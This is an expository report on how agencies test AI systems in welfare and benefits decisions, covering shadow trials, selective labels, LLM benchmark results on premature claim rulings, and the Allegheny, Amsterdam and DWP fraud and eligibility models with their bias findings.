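Reversals on appeal can give a poor estimate of the error rate. In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 denials are wrong. One in five of the wrongly refused claimants appeals (30 people), as does one in ten of the other 850 (85 people). The judge reverses 27 of the 30 wrong denials. Nine of the other 85 appellants also win, because they bring documents that the caseworker never had. The 36 reversals are 31 percent of the 115 appeals and 3.6 percent of all denials, and neither figure is close to the true error rate of 15 percent.

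Appeal rates can be very low. In American private health insurance, KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* found that the number of external appeals was only 4 percent of the number of internal appeals that patients had lost. Benefit claimants may behave differently, but an agency would need to know its own appeal rate before drawing conclusions from a lack of appeals. Appeals are even less likely to reveal wrongful approvals, because a claimant who has been paid has no reason to complain. In unemployment insurance the employer may object, but many programmes have no opposing party.

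For the nine successful appellants with new documents, the original decision may have been right on the evidence available, and the reversal may also be right. About half of the applicants whom Social Security first refused disability benefits in 2005 and 2006 eventually received them, but some may have become sicker in the meantime or found better medical records. GAO told its reviewers not to count a reversal as an underpayment if it rested on information unavailable at the time of the first decision. A shadow trial can use the same rule, but somebody has to read the appeal decision, because a database entry of "reversed" doesn't include the reason.

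Appeals are still useful for finding kinds of error. In one case that GAO reviewed, an examiner ended a worker's benefits for turning down a job. The appeal showed that the job exceeded the physical limits set by the worker's injury, and that the worker had been underpaid by more than $83,000. A few reversals like that can show the agency which rule to test more heavily in its random sample.

### How a model learns the office's mistakes

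Developers often train a model on past decisions, which teaches it to predict what the office would decide, even where that differs from what the law requires.

Many American states must consider a worker's more recent wages if the worker earned too little in the usual qualifying months. O'Rourke quotes a Department of Labor finding that only 39 percent of claimants refused for low earnings in these states received this second determination. A model trained on such files could easily learn to refuse people without checking their recent wages. The shadow trial would then log agreement between the model and caseworkers who had also skipped that step.

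When a claim can only be approved or denied, the AI and the caseworker disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. The disagreement rate is therefore *a* + *h* − 2*s*, where *a* is the AI's error rate, *h* is the caseworkers' error rate and *s* is the share of claims that both get wrong. For given values of *a* and *h*, the AI looks more accurate when it shares more mistakes with the caseworkers.

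Suppose caseworkers are wrong on 10 percent of claims. Model A is wrong on 4 percent, and its errors are independent of theirs, so both are wrong on 0.4 percent of claims. It disagrees with the caseworkers on 4 + 10 − 0.8 = 13.2 percent. Model B is wrong on 12 percent, including 9 percent where it makes the same mistake as the caseworker, so it disagrees with them on 12 + 10 − 18 = 4 percent. An agency that ranked the models by agreement with caseworkers would pick Model B, which makes three times as many errors as Model A.

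Better training data reduces the problem somewhat. Magesh and colleagues trained their question-drafting model only on claims handled by caseworkers whom managers had named as among the most experienced. That should remove many beginners' mistakes, but not the ones that experienced staff share. Choosing experienced caseworkers also doesn't help where the label is a matter of opinion, as it partly was for Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model. Finding these errors requires a reference standard from outside the training data.

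### When the right answer is "not enough information yet"

For many claims, the correct decision on the day they arrive is to ask for more information, a third option besides the approvals and denials discussed so far. In the Colorado trial, caseworkers chose to ask further questions on 87 percent of a sample of claims from people who had quit their jobs.

Afane and colleagues used constructed Colorado cases to test for premature decisions. One question concerns a worker who quit within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, when the usual rate for the job in the area was $32 to $38. The question omits two facts that are also relevant under Colorado's guidance, even though the cut sounds like a good reason to leave. They are whether the worker objected and whether colleagues in the same class took the same cut.

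The incomplete cases in this benchmark lacked between one and four critical facts, and the number missing greatly affected performance. GPT 5.2 correctly held back in 70 percent of cases with four facts missing, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM, Google's document-analysis tool, did so in only 7 percent of cases with one fact missing. The overall average on incomplete cases was 15 percent, with results ranging from 8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM to 30 percent for GPT 5.2. A file with one gap looks much like a complete one, and such files are presumably more common in a benefits office than files with several gaps.

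Part of the low average may come from the instructions, since the basic prompt asked for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and did not offer the option of withholding a decision. The models also date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, an agency should not assume that better instructions or newer models will solve the problem, because the remedies tested had drawbacks. Five well-known prompting techniques, applied to GPT 5.2 along with instructions to withhold a decision when facts were missing, reached only 49 to 64 percent accuracy on incomplete cases. When Afane and colleagues added explicit prompts to look for gaps, accuracy on those cases rose to between 84 and 96 percent, but accuracy on complete cases fell to between 50 and 74 percent.

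The checklist method that scored 89 percent overall splits the work among three model calls. The first copies the legal requirements out of the state's guidance without judging anything. The second compares each requirement with the facts and either quotes the passage that satisfies it or marks it as unaddressed. The third reviews both lists and can overturn the findings. The system issues a decision only if no critical gap remains. Without the separate review, accuracy on incomplete cases dropped from 89 to 70 percent, and a single call doing all three jobs scored 75 percent.

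Suppose a shadow trial logs only "approve" or "deny". One thousand contested claims arrive, all with an important fact missing, and the AI denies every one. Over the next few weeks, the caseworkers send questionnaires, read the answers and deny 600 of the claims. The log counts the AI as right on 600 claims and wrong on 400. But the AI ruled too early on all 1,000, so the 600 matches don't measure its judgment. The comparison can also be unfair to the AI, because the caseworkers had answers that it never received.

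To catch this, the system has to name the missing fact when it answers "more facts needed". The caseworkers' side of the log already contains a rough equivalent, since sending a questionnaire means somebody thought the file was incomplete. But caseworkers sometimes ask needless questions or fail to ask necessary ones, so the expert who re-decides the original file should first say whether it was ready for a decision.

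The experts also need a rule for conflicting accounts. The checklist method treats a conflict between worker and employer on a decisive point as a gap to resolve by further fact-finding. But further questions may produce nothing new, and the caseworker must then decide whom to believe. Unless the rule sets a limit on fact-finding, a system could avoid every wrongful denial by asking for more facts indefinitely. Each needless request delays a payment, so the agency should count it as an error too.

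## Which errors stay hidden because only the caseworker's decision took effect?

In a shadow-mode trial only the caseworker's decision takes effect, so the agency doesn't see what the AI's decision would have led to. An expert who rereads a file can still say whether the facts in it entitled the claimant to the benefit. But if a fraud model flags a claim that nobody investigates, rereading the file may not reveal whether the claimant lied. And if a model recommends emergency rent money for a tenant who never receives it, no expert can say whether the money would have kept that tenant housed.

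### Two outcomes for each case

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Suppose an agency can either give a tenant rent money (1) or not (0). Y(1) is what happens to the tenant with the money, and Y(0) is what happens without it. Let D be the caseworker's decision and A the AI's. The agency observes Y(D), but it would need Y(A) to judge the AI by its results.

When the AI and the caseworker agree, the AI's decision would have led to the same outcome as the caseworker's. When they disagree, only the caseworker's decision takes effect, so the agency never observes the outcome of the AI's. An agency with 92 percent agreement is missing that outcome in only 8 percent of cases, but those are the only cases in which following the AI would have changed the decision.

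Even where the AI and the caseworker agree, the notation assumes that a person's outcome depends only on the decision itself, not on who made it or what the agency decided about other people (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). Benefit decisions can violate both parts of this assumption. An AI might approve in a day a claim that takes a caseworker six weeks, and a tenant could lose the flat while waiting for the caseworker. A rent fund that helps one tenant also has less left for the next.

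When the AI and the caseworker disagree, how much the outcome shows about who was right can depend on which of them favored approval. D'Amour once advised a small-loans company whose staff decided on applications. If an officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. But no such record existed for loans that the AI would have approved and the officer refused, because those loans were never made.

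Benefit decisions raise three different sorts of question, and a fresh reading of the file settles only one of them.

| Question | Does the agency's decision change the answer? | What could reveal the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the facts in the file entitle this worker to benefits? | No | A blind re-decision |
| Did this claimant hide a job? | No | An investigation |
| Would rent money have kept this tenant housed? | Yes | Nothing, for one tenant; for a group, a comparison with similar people who got a different decision |

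The agency could still discover a hidden job later, because the job exists whether or not anyone looks for it. The tenant's case is harder because the agency can observe the outcome under only one of the two possible decisions, either Y(0) or Y(1).

### How uninvestigated claims come to count as honest

Fraud models suffer from selective labels, meaning the agency knows the true answer only for cases that received a certain decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) coined the term. Bail, which Kleinberg and colleagues studied in 2018, is a standard example because a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases them.

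*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as Y = Z × Y\*. For fraud, Y\* is 1 if the claim is fraudulent, Z is 1 if somebody investigated it, and each is otherwise 0. Y is therefore 0 both for an honest claim that investigators cleared and for a fraudulent claim that nobody investigated.

Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims, of which 300 are fraudulent. Staff investigate 500 claims and find 100 of the frauds. A model running in shadow mode flags 400 claims. Staff happen to investigate 100 of those as part of their 500, and find 50 frauds. The other 300 flagged claims include 90 frauds that nobody discovers.

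| | If uninvestigated claims count as honest | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |
| Honest claims flagged | 350 | 260 |
| Frauds the model missed | 50 | 160 |

The records overstate how often the model wrongly flags honest claims, because 90 correct flags appear as false ones. They also overstate how well it finds fraud, because 110 frauds that both the model and the staff missed appear as honest claims.

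Leaving out the uninvestigated claims overstates the model's precision. Among the 100 flagged claims that staff investigated, the model was right 50 percent of the time, compared with the true 35 percent for all flagged claims. Staff had picked those 100 because they looked suspicious, so fraud was more common among them. *AI as an intervention* describes the same problem with software that detects heart disease from an electrocardiogram. Only patients who also had an echocardiogram, a much more expensive scan, have a confirmed diagnosis. The software's precision among them may not hold for the other patients with an electrocardiogram, in whom doctors might be missing the disease.

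### Random investigations

The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of the claims that staff left alone. If investigators examined 100 of the 300 flagged claims in the example, they would find about 30 frauds, suggesting about 90 among all 300. This works if the selection is random and the investigators correctly determine whether each claim is fraudulent without knowing which ones the model flagged.

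Missed frauds take more work to count. The 9,200 claims that neither the staff nor the model flagged contain 110 frauds, so a random sample of 200 would turn up two or three. An estimate based on that sample could easily be double the true number, or zero.

Random investigations can also conflict with the rules of a shadow trial. Unlike rereading a file, an investigation may mean interviews, demands for documents and a delayed payment for the claimant, so drawing extra cases from the flagged group would let the hidden outputs affect claimants. The agency can avoid this by drawing from all 9,500 uninvestigated claims without looking at the flags. It would then need nearly 3,200 investigations to include 100 flagged claims, and about 3,100 of them would be of honest people. An agency that already audits payments at random can use those audits instead.

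### Comparing strict and lenient officials

Officials differ in how often they investigate, so the records show the true outcome for more of some officials' cases than others'. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method called contraction. For bail, an analyst starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, whose many releases provide the most outcomes. The analyst then removes the defendants whom the model ranks as riskiest until the group is as small as the one a stricter judge would release, and compares how many defendants in each group went on to fail.

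For fraud, the analyst would start with the caseworker who investigates the most claims. Suppose two caseworkers each receive 1,000 claims. One investigates 300 and finds 40 frauds, while the other investigates 100 and finds 18. The analyst ranks the first caseworker's 300 claims by the model's score and keeps the top 100. If those contain 28 frauds, the model appears to choose better than the second caseworker, who found 18 with the same number of investigations.

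The comparison is fair only if both caseworkers receive similar claims, as the disability examiners in Maestas and colleagues' study largely did. A major advantage of contraction is that it accounts for things officials notice but nobody records, such as a claimant's hesitation on the telephone. But the model in this example chose only among claims that a caseworker had already found suspicious, so that caseworker deserves part of the credit for finding the 28 frauds. The method also provides no information about claims that every official leaves alone.

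### Statistical adjustment

An analyst can also estimate the missing answers from similar claims whose answers are known. If staff found fraud in 10 percent of the investigated claims from small construction firms, the analyst might assume the same rate among the uninvestigated ones.

This adjustment requires that, among claims that look alike in the records, staff chose which to investigate for reasons unrelated to fraud. Suppose 100 claims look identical in the data, and staff investigate 20 of them because former employers phoned in tips. They find 10 frauds. The adjustment would predict 40 more among the other 80, when there might be almost none. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) report in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* that many published methods nevertheless assume past decisions depended only on recorded facts. They warn that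 ignoring unrecorded facts makes evaluations misleading.

Adjustment also requires that every kind of claim had some chance of being investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this assumption is rarely reasonable. If caseworkers always approve claims from retired teachers without investigating them, there are no investigated claims of that kind to learn from, so the data cannot show whether the caseworkers are right.

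### Bounds instead of a single figure

An agency that doesn't trust these assumptions can calculate the best and worst cases. In the fraud example, anywhere from none to all of the 300 uninvestigated flags might be right, so the model's precision is between 12.5 percent (50 out of 400) and 87.5 percent (350 out of 400). Counting uninvestigated claims as honest gives the lower figure. The range includes the true 35 percent, but it is too wide to rule out most figures a vendor might quote.

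D'Amour gives the width of such a range as (1 + ℓ) × p for the loans example, where the lender wants to know whether the AI or its officers make costlier mistakes. Here p is the share of all applications that an officer refused and the AI would have approved, and ℓ is the cost of a wrongful refusal relative to a wrongful approval. If p is 5 percent and both errors cost the same, the range is 10 percentage points wide. The share is doubled because each of these applications is either the AI's mistake or the officer's, and switching one from the AI's to the officer's changes the difference between their error counts by two.

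A live experiment can narrow the range. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) studies experiments in which officials see AI advice on a random selection of cases and still make every decision themselves. In lending, for example, random selection means that the cases with and without advice contain about the same share of applicants who would repay. If officers with advice make 40 more loans that are repaid per 1,000 applications, they must have wrongly refused 40 fewer good applicants. The lender can therefore compare wrongful refusals between the two groups without observing whether any refused applicant would have repaid. The method still gives only a range for the errors of an AI deciding alone, but combining both groups makes that range narrower than comparing the AI with the most lenient officials does. A shadow trial can't provide this evidence, because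 its officials never see the advice.

Recent work still relies on assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, from June 2026, gives partial answers for certain measures of error when officials knew things that aren't in the records. It gives exact figures only under the same two conditions that statistical adjustment needs.

### The Allegheny County rental-assistance trial

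Allegheny County pays overdue rent for tenants facing eviction. Tenants must apply, usually through a helpline, and then wait their turn. Some lose their homes before a social worker reaches their application, and others never apply. In a typical group of tenants facing eviction, about 75 became homeless within a year, and about 50 of those had not applied.

The model that Vajiac and colleagues tested in shadow mode covers every tenant with a recent eviction case, whether or not the tenant has asked for help. In September 2022, it listed the 100 tenants most likely to use homelessness services, such as shelters, within a year. The team chose 100 because the county can help about that many people a month.

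| People on the list | Used homelessness services within a year | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received rental assistance | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Received none | 18 | 70 | 88 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Of the 18 people who used the services without having received aid, 17 had never asked for it, and the county's process had missed them.

Choosing tenants at random would have found about two future service users, so the model's 22 is a large improvement. Its advantage over a simple rule is less certain. On past data, ranking tenants by how recently they had been homeless averaged 15 percent precision, compared with 20 percent for the best models. With 100 people, the shadow result is compatible with a true rate of about 14 to 31 percent, so this trial alone doesn't show that the model beats the rule.

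The aid that some people received also affects the 22 percent. The model predicts Y(0), whether a tenant would use homelessness services without aid. The county observed Y(0) for the 88 people who got no aid, but Y(1), the outcome with aid, for the other 12. Four of those 12 used services. If rental assistance never pushes anyone towards a shelter, those four would have used services without it too. The other eight may have stayed housed because of the aid, or they may never have needed it. Without any aid, between 22 and 30 of the 100 would therefore have used services. Vajiac and colleagues therefore call their 22 percent a lower bound, assuming that the aid works.

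The trial's own figures are not enough to test that assumption. A third of the people who received aid went on to use homelessness services, compared with a fifth of those who didn't. This could mean that the money did harm, or that the people who applied and got through the waiting list were in deeper trouble to begin with, and 12 people are too few to tell.

Other studies provide better evidence. *Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?* (Phillips and Sullivan, 2023), a randomised trial, found that payments averaging nearly $2,000 reduced homelessness by 3.8 percentage points from a base of 4.1 percent. Vajiac and colleagues also cite a Chicago study in which people who called while funds were available were 76 percent less likely to become homeless within six months than people who called when the money had run out. *Preventing homelessness a statistical art to predict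 and measure the unknown* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) points out that the randomised trial's low base rate suggests much of the money went to people who would have stayed housed anyway. This is one reason to want a predictive model.

However, money may not help the people at highest risk the most. A prediction that a tenant will become homeless can be correct even if paying the rent wouldn't prevent it. The trial therefore doesn't show how many of the 17 missed people the county could have kept housed. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, says in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention* that "very high risk folks" probably need more than money, whereas families with children can often avoid homelessness with financial help. Phillips and Sullivan instead found larger effects among people without children and people who had been homeless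 before. Their evidence is stronger because it comes from random assignment, but their participants were at much lower risk than the people on Allegheny's list.

The homelessness records also omit people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas unless they use a service, so some of the 78 apparent false alarms may have been correct. Others may have been early, since of 100 people the model flagged in a backtest for May 2019, 25 used homelessness services within one year and 32 within four.

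The model is also much worse at predicting first-time homelessness, which the 22 percent figure doesn't reflect. In backtests, it found 55 percent of the people who became homeless again but only 4 percent of those who became homeless for the first time. Most people who receive aid through the existing process have never been homeless, so if the county replaced that process with the model's list, it would move money away from a group whose future homelessness the model almost entirely misses.

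Vajiac and colleagues planned a randomised trial to measure what the shadow trial could not. They would draw up one list from the county's process and another from the model, then randomly choose who on each list received aid. Comparing the people without aid across the two lists would show which method finds those at greater risk, and comparing people with and without aid on the same list would show whether the money helps them. But the county would have to refuse eligible applicants whom it would otherwise have paid. As an alternative, the team considered using days when the money happened to run out, as the Chicago study had done.

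Baumann (2025), one of the model's developers, reports in the dissertation *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that the randomised trial began in early 2025. By then the county was using the model to make weekly lists of about 30 people, whom staff and partner organisations contact through services they already use. The county still serves everyone who asks for help, so the trial tests the model's list as an addition to the old process, not a replacement for it. Baumann reports no results.

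Katy Collins, the department's chief analytics officer, told Data-Smart City Solutions that many people who received help in the pilot were still housed. This is weak evidence that the aid worked, because 70 of the 88 people on the 2022 list who received no aid also went the whole year without using homelessness services.

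## What did shadow testing of welfare models predict, and what happened in live use?

Amsterdam tested a welfare model on real applications without consequences for the applicants, corrected a bias the test revealed, and then used the corrected model live for three months. The city dropped the model because of the results. It gave journalists its code and ran their analyses on its data, which makes the forecast unusually easy to compare with the outcome.

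### Smart Check and its pre-pilot

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to the enforcement department. Investigators there may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, but not the decision on the benefit.

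The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Internal documents projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared debt collection.

The model described in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calculated a risk score from 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, although they knew other features might correlate with these. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". Applications that scored above 0.56 would go to enforcement.

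In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, and their findings did not affect the applicants. This "pre-pilot" was, strictly speaking, a backtest, because the applications had arrived before the model scored them. But the new expert judgments made it a much better test than comparing the model with old decisions. Its main weakness was that experts did not re-investigate the unflagged applications. The city had to assume that caseworkers had missed nothing in those, so selective labels affected its count of missed cases.

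To check for bias, the city first had to decide which errors to compare between groups. Lighthouse Reports illustrates four common measures with results from the original model.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (statistical parity) | Flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
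| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the four measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of its flags on them was wrong. An imperfect model generally cannot be fair on all four measures at once if the share of applications worth investigating differs between groups. Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

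On that measure, the pre-pilot showed that the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that, unlike the model, they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

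The city then reweighted the training data. Among applicants worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among applicants not worth investigating, it did the opposite. This weakened the link the model had learned between features common among non-Western applicants and being worth investigating.

After reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same, but the gap in their false discovery rates grew. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, warned that equal treatment by migration background would not guarantee fair treatment of groups such as women with a migration background.

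In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The Municipality of Amsterdam wrote in its public algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, that the model would treat almost all groups more equally than the existing process, choose applications better than staff, and cause fewer needless investigations.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. An enforcement employee checked whether each flagged application was worth investigating. If it was, a second employee investigated, and a third, from the income department, made the final decision. Staff could still refer applications that the model had not flagged.

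| | Forecast before the pilot | Result of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of investigations | Lower | Higher |
| Share of investigations justified | Higher than with caseworkers | About the same |
| Wrong flags by nationality | About equal | More often Dutch applicants |
| Wrong flags by sex | More often men | More often women, by 22 percent |

Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social affairs in the city government, stopped the project in late November 2023. Project manager Paul de Koning had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but agreed that the city could not say for certain that the model didn't discriminate. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consulting firm. It went back to screening by caseworkers. The city had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals but had not corrected it.

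### Testing the explanations

The most obvious possible cause is the training data. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas in ordinary work the city's staff flagged only about 7 percent of people. The table shows what happens to 1,000 applications if a model catches 70 percent of those worth investigating and wrongly flags 30 percent of the others.

| | Half worth investigating | 7 percent worth investigating |
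|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 500 | 70 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 49 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 279 |
| All flags | 500 | 328 |
| Precision | 70% | 15% |

The model distinguishes the two kinds of application equally well in both columns. Precision falls because there are now 930 people it could wrongly flag instead of 500. It would also send about a third of all applicants to enforcement, nearly five times as many as the caseworkers did.

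The true share may have been lower than 7 percent, since that figure counts people staff flagged, and most investigations found nothing. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that opposed Smart Check, put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3 percent. At that rate, precision in the example would be under 7 percent.

But the example probably overstates the false positive rate, and therefore how poor the flags were. Everyone in the training data, including those who turned out to be honest, had already seemed suspicious to staff. Ordinary honest applicants would look less suspicious, so the model should wrongly flag a smaller share of them. The pilot supports this, because the share of investigations that were justified stayed close to the caseworkers' level. The difference in base rates is still a good explanation for the rise in investigations.

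Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was too low and that the city could easily have fixed this by raising it. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities when half of the cases were worth investigating, and only this proportion changed. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. A fall in the proportion from 50 to 7 percent multiplies these odds by 0.07/0.93, reducing them to about 0.096. An applicant just over the threshold would then have had only about a 9 percent chance of being worth investigating. To flag only people with at least a 56 percent chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94, and it would then have missed many more of the applications it was looking for.

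A shadow run on new applications would have exposed this problem with little effort. The city would not have needed experts to notice that the model was flagging far more people than its caseworkers did.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group not worth investigating, so it changes with the base rate, the share that is worth investigating, even if the model stays the same. The figures for the original model imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in that data and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating. Suppose reweighting had brought both groups to a false positive share of 15 percent on similar data. The false positive rates would then have been 28 percent for Dutch applicants and 37 percent for non-Dutch applicants. If only 7 percent of each group were worth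 investigating in live use, the false positive shares would become 26 and 35 percent. The model would still have been biased against non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot showed the opposite bias, so a change in base rates alone is a poor explanation.

Subjective labels could explain more of it. The city admitted that staff could interpret "investigation-worthy" differently. In the pilot, the wrong flags fell mostly on Dutch applicants and women, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often. Enforcement staff may have been quicker to clear people in those groups, which would make any screening method appear biased against them. Nobody has shown that this happened. The city could have checked by having two experts separately judge the same files, with the flags and the applicants' nationality and sex removed.

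Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, a relative difference of 22 percent. The gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the true gap could be zero. If the rates were 30 and 36.6 percent instead, the gap would be 6.6 points with a margin of 4.6, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Comparisons between nationalities are even less certain if one group is small. De Koning's extra 12 months would have brought in about 6,400 applications at the pilot's pace, enough to halve the margins.

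The clearest omission is a shadow run of the reweighted model on new applications, which neither Lighthouse Reports nor the city's register mentions. The team behind the kidney-ultrasound model ran a second silent trial to test it after retraining. Amsterdam had the data to do the same, because about 14 months passed between the last pre-pilot application and the start of the pilot. At the pilot's pace, more than 7,000 people would have applied in that time.

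If experts had re-investigated a sample of those applications, both flagged and unflagged, the city would probably have discovered the flat hit rate before the model affected anyone. It might also have discovered the reversed bias, unless that came from how staff handled live flags, which a shadow run could not have tested.

The pilot cannot show which explanation is right because it had no concurrent control. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application at the same time as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's register fits the Lighthouse account better, since it describes employees checking applications the model had already flagged. That leaves only the caseworkers' results from an earlier period for comparison. If the applicants of summer 2023 were different, or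 if investigators had become stricter, the change would be wrongly attributed to the model. Sending a random half of the applications through the old screening would have avoided this problem.

### Universal Credit advances in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) built such a comparison into live use. Universal Credit is the country's main working-age benefit, and new claimants can ask for an advance, a loan to live on until their first payment. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the department made 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025.

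The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes a machine-learning model that the department has used since May 2022 to find requests that may be fraudulent. The system pauses payment on a high-risk request until a caseworker reviews it and decides whether to pay.

Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, written when the department's 2021–22 accounts came out, reports that DWP had trialled the model and planned to start using it soon to stop payments. This suggests something close to a shadow trial, but DWP has not published enough to confirm that caseworkers couldn't see the outputs. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), a study of 51 freedom-of-information requests, found that the department also refused to disclose the model's error rate. Outsiders therefore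 can't check whether the trial predicted the live results.

More information is public about the fairness tests done before launch. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2023) covers tests for bias by age, gender and pregnancy in the analytics products that DWP was then using. The results were largely inconclusive, partly because there was too little training data to assess small groups, but some models were biased towards selecting older claimants. DWP considered some bias against people over 25 natural, because fraudsters often claim to be over 25 to get a higher payment. It repeated the analysis weekly and told the auditors that it had found no further significant disparities.

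### The random comparison

The model refers high-risk requests to caseworkers, and DWP adds a random sample of requests the model rated low-risk. Caseworkers receive no risk score and aren't told whether a referral came from the model. This is similar to a blind re-decision, except that the decision takes effect and a claimant chosen at random may have to wait for the money. The low-risk sample shows how much fraud the model misses, which Amsterdam could not learn from its flagged applications.

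DWP combines random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions" and calculates the share that caseworkers find fraudulent. The share among the model's referrals is 2.9 times as high. "In equal proportions" presumably means that DWP samples the same fraction of each group, so that the combined sample resembles all requests. A sample that was half high-risk and half low-risk could not give a ratio of 2.9. If caseworkers found a share *h* of high-risk requests and a share *l* of low-risk ones fraudulent, they would find (*h* + *l*)/2 of that sample fraudulent. The ratio would then be 2*h*/(*h* + *l*), which cannot exceed 2.

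On that reading, the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as random selection would. This is good evidence that it does better than chance. Both groups are reviewed at the same time, so ordinary drift can't account for the difference. But it does not show that most referrals are right. If 2 percent of all requests are fraudulent, about 6 percent of referrals are. DWP estimates that fraud and error accounted for between nothing and £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid out, or at most 7.5 percent. If the share of fraudulent requests were that high, about 22 percent of referrals would be correct and the rest would delay honest claimants.

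A more exact figure isn't available because DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent, as Schofield, its most senior official, wrote in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025). Over three years, caseworkers rejected around 7,000 requests the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million.

Even the blind reviews are an imperfect reference standard, because DWP counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refuses to pay. DWP could therefore count an honest claimant who can't produce the requested evidence as a fraud case that the model caught. DWP also trains the model on past outcomes, so such a mistake could lead it to flag similar people, which is one possible source of performative shift.

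### What the fairness analyses found

An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department still had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment. For the 2025 assessment, it calculated how often the model referred each group and how often those referrals were correct, then compared both rates with those of a comparison group.

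| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

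The pre-launch tests had given some sign of a bias against older claimants, and it was clear in live use. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, although referrals of the older group were much less likely to be correct. For people aged 66 and over, the ratio was 49, but they made up only 0.1 percent of the data, and most people of that age cannot claim Universal Credit.

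DWP tests fairness by checking whether the two ratios are consistent. It judged the results for couples to be good because both ratios were below 1. But both ratios can be below 1 even when there is a large disparity. Couples were referred almost as often as single people, though their referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be correct.

Amsterdam's measure shows the burden on honest claimants more clearly. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and about the same share of referrals was wrong in both groups. Non-UK nationals were therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly referred. People aged 55 to 65 were at least 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly referred as the comparison group, because they were referred more often and a larger share of their referrals was wrong.

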